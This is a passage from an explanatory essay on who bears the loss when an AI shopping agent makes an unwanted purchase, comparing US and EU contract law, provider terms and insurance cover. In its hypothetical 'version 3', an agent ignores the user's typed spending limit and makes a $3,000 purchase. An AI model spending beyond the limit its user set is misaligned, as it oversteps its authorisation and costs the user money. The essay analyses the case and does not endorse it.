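California also restricts liability waivers and caps on grounds other than unconscionability. Its Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that an agreement generally cannot release someone from liability for future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), it held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury, though it left companies free to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

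That freedom makes the economic loss rule harsher for users, because the rule leaves them with only a contract in which the provider promises very little and caps what it will pay.

### The two bookings under OpenAI's terms

Suppose the user is an American consumer who has paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year. In version 1, they bear the whole $400. They accepted responsibility for the agent's transactions, and OpenAI could argue that "around $200" was not a clear instruction. The $240 cap on OpenAI's liability hardly matters, because OpenAI did not promise that the agent would ask about every possible second meaning.

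Arguing unconscionability would not help the user much in version 1. Even if a court struck out the cap and the disclaimer, the user would still have to prove that it was careless to let the agent make a non-refundable payment without showing the total.

The terms make a much bigger difference in version 3. The user set a limit, as OpenAI requires, and the agent ignored it. Even if the user proved a breach, the cap would limit their recovery to $240 of the $3,000, so they would still lose $2,760. OpenAI might also call the price of the package an indirect loss, although an unwanted purchase is a direct result of a shopping agent's failure.

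To recover more, the user would need a court to reject the cap and find that OpenAI owed them a duty of reasonable care despite the "as is" clause. The user's best argument is that the terms are one-sided, because OpenAI requires users to set limits but accepts almost no responsibility for obeying them. OpenAI could answer that it charges $20 a month and can't guarantee purchases of any size at that price. A court might well accept that answer unless there was evidence of gross negligence, such as proof that the company knew its agents often broke typed limits and did nothing about it.

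### Stronger rights for European consumers

EU law gives consumers more protection. Under the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. A €100 cap on compensation for a €3,000 loss could be one of these terms.

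The 2019 directive on digital content and services adds a minimum standard of quality. A digital service must suit the normal uses of such services and perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking account of the provider's advertising. The provider can depart from that standard only if it specifically tells the consumer about the shortcoming and the consumer separately agrees to it. A general warning that an agent may make errors would not be enough.

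An agent that ignores a typed limit probably fails this test, but one that reads a hotel budget as a nightly price probably passes. The directive's own remedies are fixing the service, reducing its price or ending the contract, which might return a €20 subscription fee but not €3,000. It leaves damages to national law, which often allows a claim for financial loss caused by a breach of contract. A European user in version 3 may therefore recover money under the contract that the Product Liability Directive would not provide.

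Providers adjust their terms to these rules. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for UK residents, which took effect that May and have since been replaced, still made users responsible for all actions. But Anthropic accepted liability for foreseeable loss from its own negligence or breach of the terms, and an unwanted purchase is a foreseeable result of an agent ignoring a spending limit. The terms also preserved paying subscribers' statutory right to a service of satisfactory quality.

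Under the European Law Institute's 2025 model rules, the supplier of an assistant would have to give the consumer a way to confirm or object to a contract, deal with conflicts of interest, and warn users about problematic trading partners. For example, a supplier that learned that a booking site kept adding conference tickets to room orders would have to tell its users. These duties could prevent some losses, but they don't bind anyone until a legislature adopts them or a contract includes them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes the institute's joint project with UNCITRAL to write such contract terms for consumers as well as businesses.

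### Insurance for an unwanted booking

Most household policies do not cover purchases the buyer regrets. Ordinary travel insurance refunds a cancelled trip only for listed reasons, such as illness. American insurers also sell "cancel for any reason" cover, which typically returns 50% to 75% of non-refundable costs if the traveller buys it soon after booking and cancels at least two days before departure. In version 1, this cover would pay $300 to $450 of the $600, but the user would have to give up the room.

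Some agents come with limited purchase protection. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that Meta's agent, Muse, is the first to qualify for the protections of Link, a payment service from Stripe. Link's help page lists these limits per claim:

- £500 for damage, loss or theft
- £500 for price protection
- £250 for no-fee returns
- £1,000 for a refund guarantee

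Muse launched only in the United States, so its users may get different limits. The listed categories do not include a misunderstanding between user and agent. Free returns would help someone whose agent ordered the wrong shoes, but not someone whose agent booked the wrong hotel room.

Businesses usually have more insurance, although much of it does not fit this loss either:

| Policy | What usually triggers it | Whether it covers a mistaken purchase |
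|---|---|---|
| General liability | The firm injures someone or damages their property | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Professional liability | A customer claims that the firm's services caused a loss | Possibly, if a customer sues a provider or deployer, but not for the firm's own unwanted booking |
| Crime | Theft or fraud | No, because nobody acted dishonestly |
| Cyber | A security breach or system failure | Usually not, because the agent had permission to use the card |

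Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including professional liability. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

The general liability exclusions don't affect the hotel bookings, which those policies never covered. They could matter if an agent booked a spa session that burned someone. An exclusion in a professional liability policy is more serious for deployers, because an airline would probably claim on that policy if its chatbot misquoted a fare.

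Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered policies since 2018 that pay when a system performs worse than its supplier guaranteed. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that also pays only if the system underperforms. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

That trigger poorly suits a single misread instruction. An agent that always reads hotel budgets as nightly prices is performing as well as it did when the insurer assessed it. Even the $3,000 package might not be covered if the agent broke limits no more often than its tests had predicted. These policies protect a company if its system gets worse, but the user needs protection against the errors a system makes when it is performing normally.

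### Whether providers should cover the loss themselves

A provider could act as an insurer by refunding bad purchases and adding the cost to its prices. It has millions of users, so it can predict its losses much better than one user can. Unlike a user who loses $3,000, it could also reduce losses by improving the agent.

If, as assumed earlier, 2% of users who write "around $200" mean the whole stay and each loses $400, refunds in version 1 would cost an average of $8 a booking. If the agent breaks a typed limit once in 10,000 bookings and each breach costs $3,000, refunds in version 3 would average 30 cents. For someone who makes two bookings a month, the provider would pay about $16 a month for misreadings and 60 cents for overreach. Both error rates are invented, but refunds for overreach should cost much less than refunds for misreadings as long as agents rarely break typed limits.

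The usual objection to such refunds is that users would take less care. Someone who knows the provider will pay has less reason to type "in total". If the share of misread budgets rose from 2% to 3%, the cost would rise from $8 to $12 a booking.

A related problem is that the provider can't easily verify a claim. Only the user knows whether they meant $200 a night or $200 for the stay, so anyone who regretted a $600 room could claim that the agent had misunderstood. The provider could reduce both problems by refunding only half the loss or having the user bear the first $100.

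Both objections are weak in version 3. The user took care by setting a limit, and the $700 figure is in writing, so the provider can check the claim in seconds.

The provider decides which actions the user sees. This weakens a reply providers may make, that users can prevent overreach by supervising the agent, as OpenAI requires. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta designed Muse to ask only about more sensitive actions, partly to avoid reflexive approvals. The provider is better placed than the user to prevent errors in actions the agent takes without asking.

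A better reason for caps is that many losses could happen at once. If a faulty update made an agent ignore limits on 100,000 bookings and each mistake cost $3,000, the provider would owe $300 million without a cap. Insurers also worry about simultaneous losses, because they use premiums from unaffected customers to pay claims, and few customers would be unaffected if nearly all of them had the same fault.

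That risk justifies some limit on liability, but not one based on the subscription fee, which is unrelated to how much an agent can spend. A provider could refund up to $5,000 for each purchase that breaks a typed limit and cap the total for claims from one fault. It could also release updates to a small group of users first, so that a fault would affect only a few hundred bookings before anyone noticed it.
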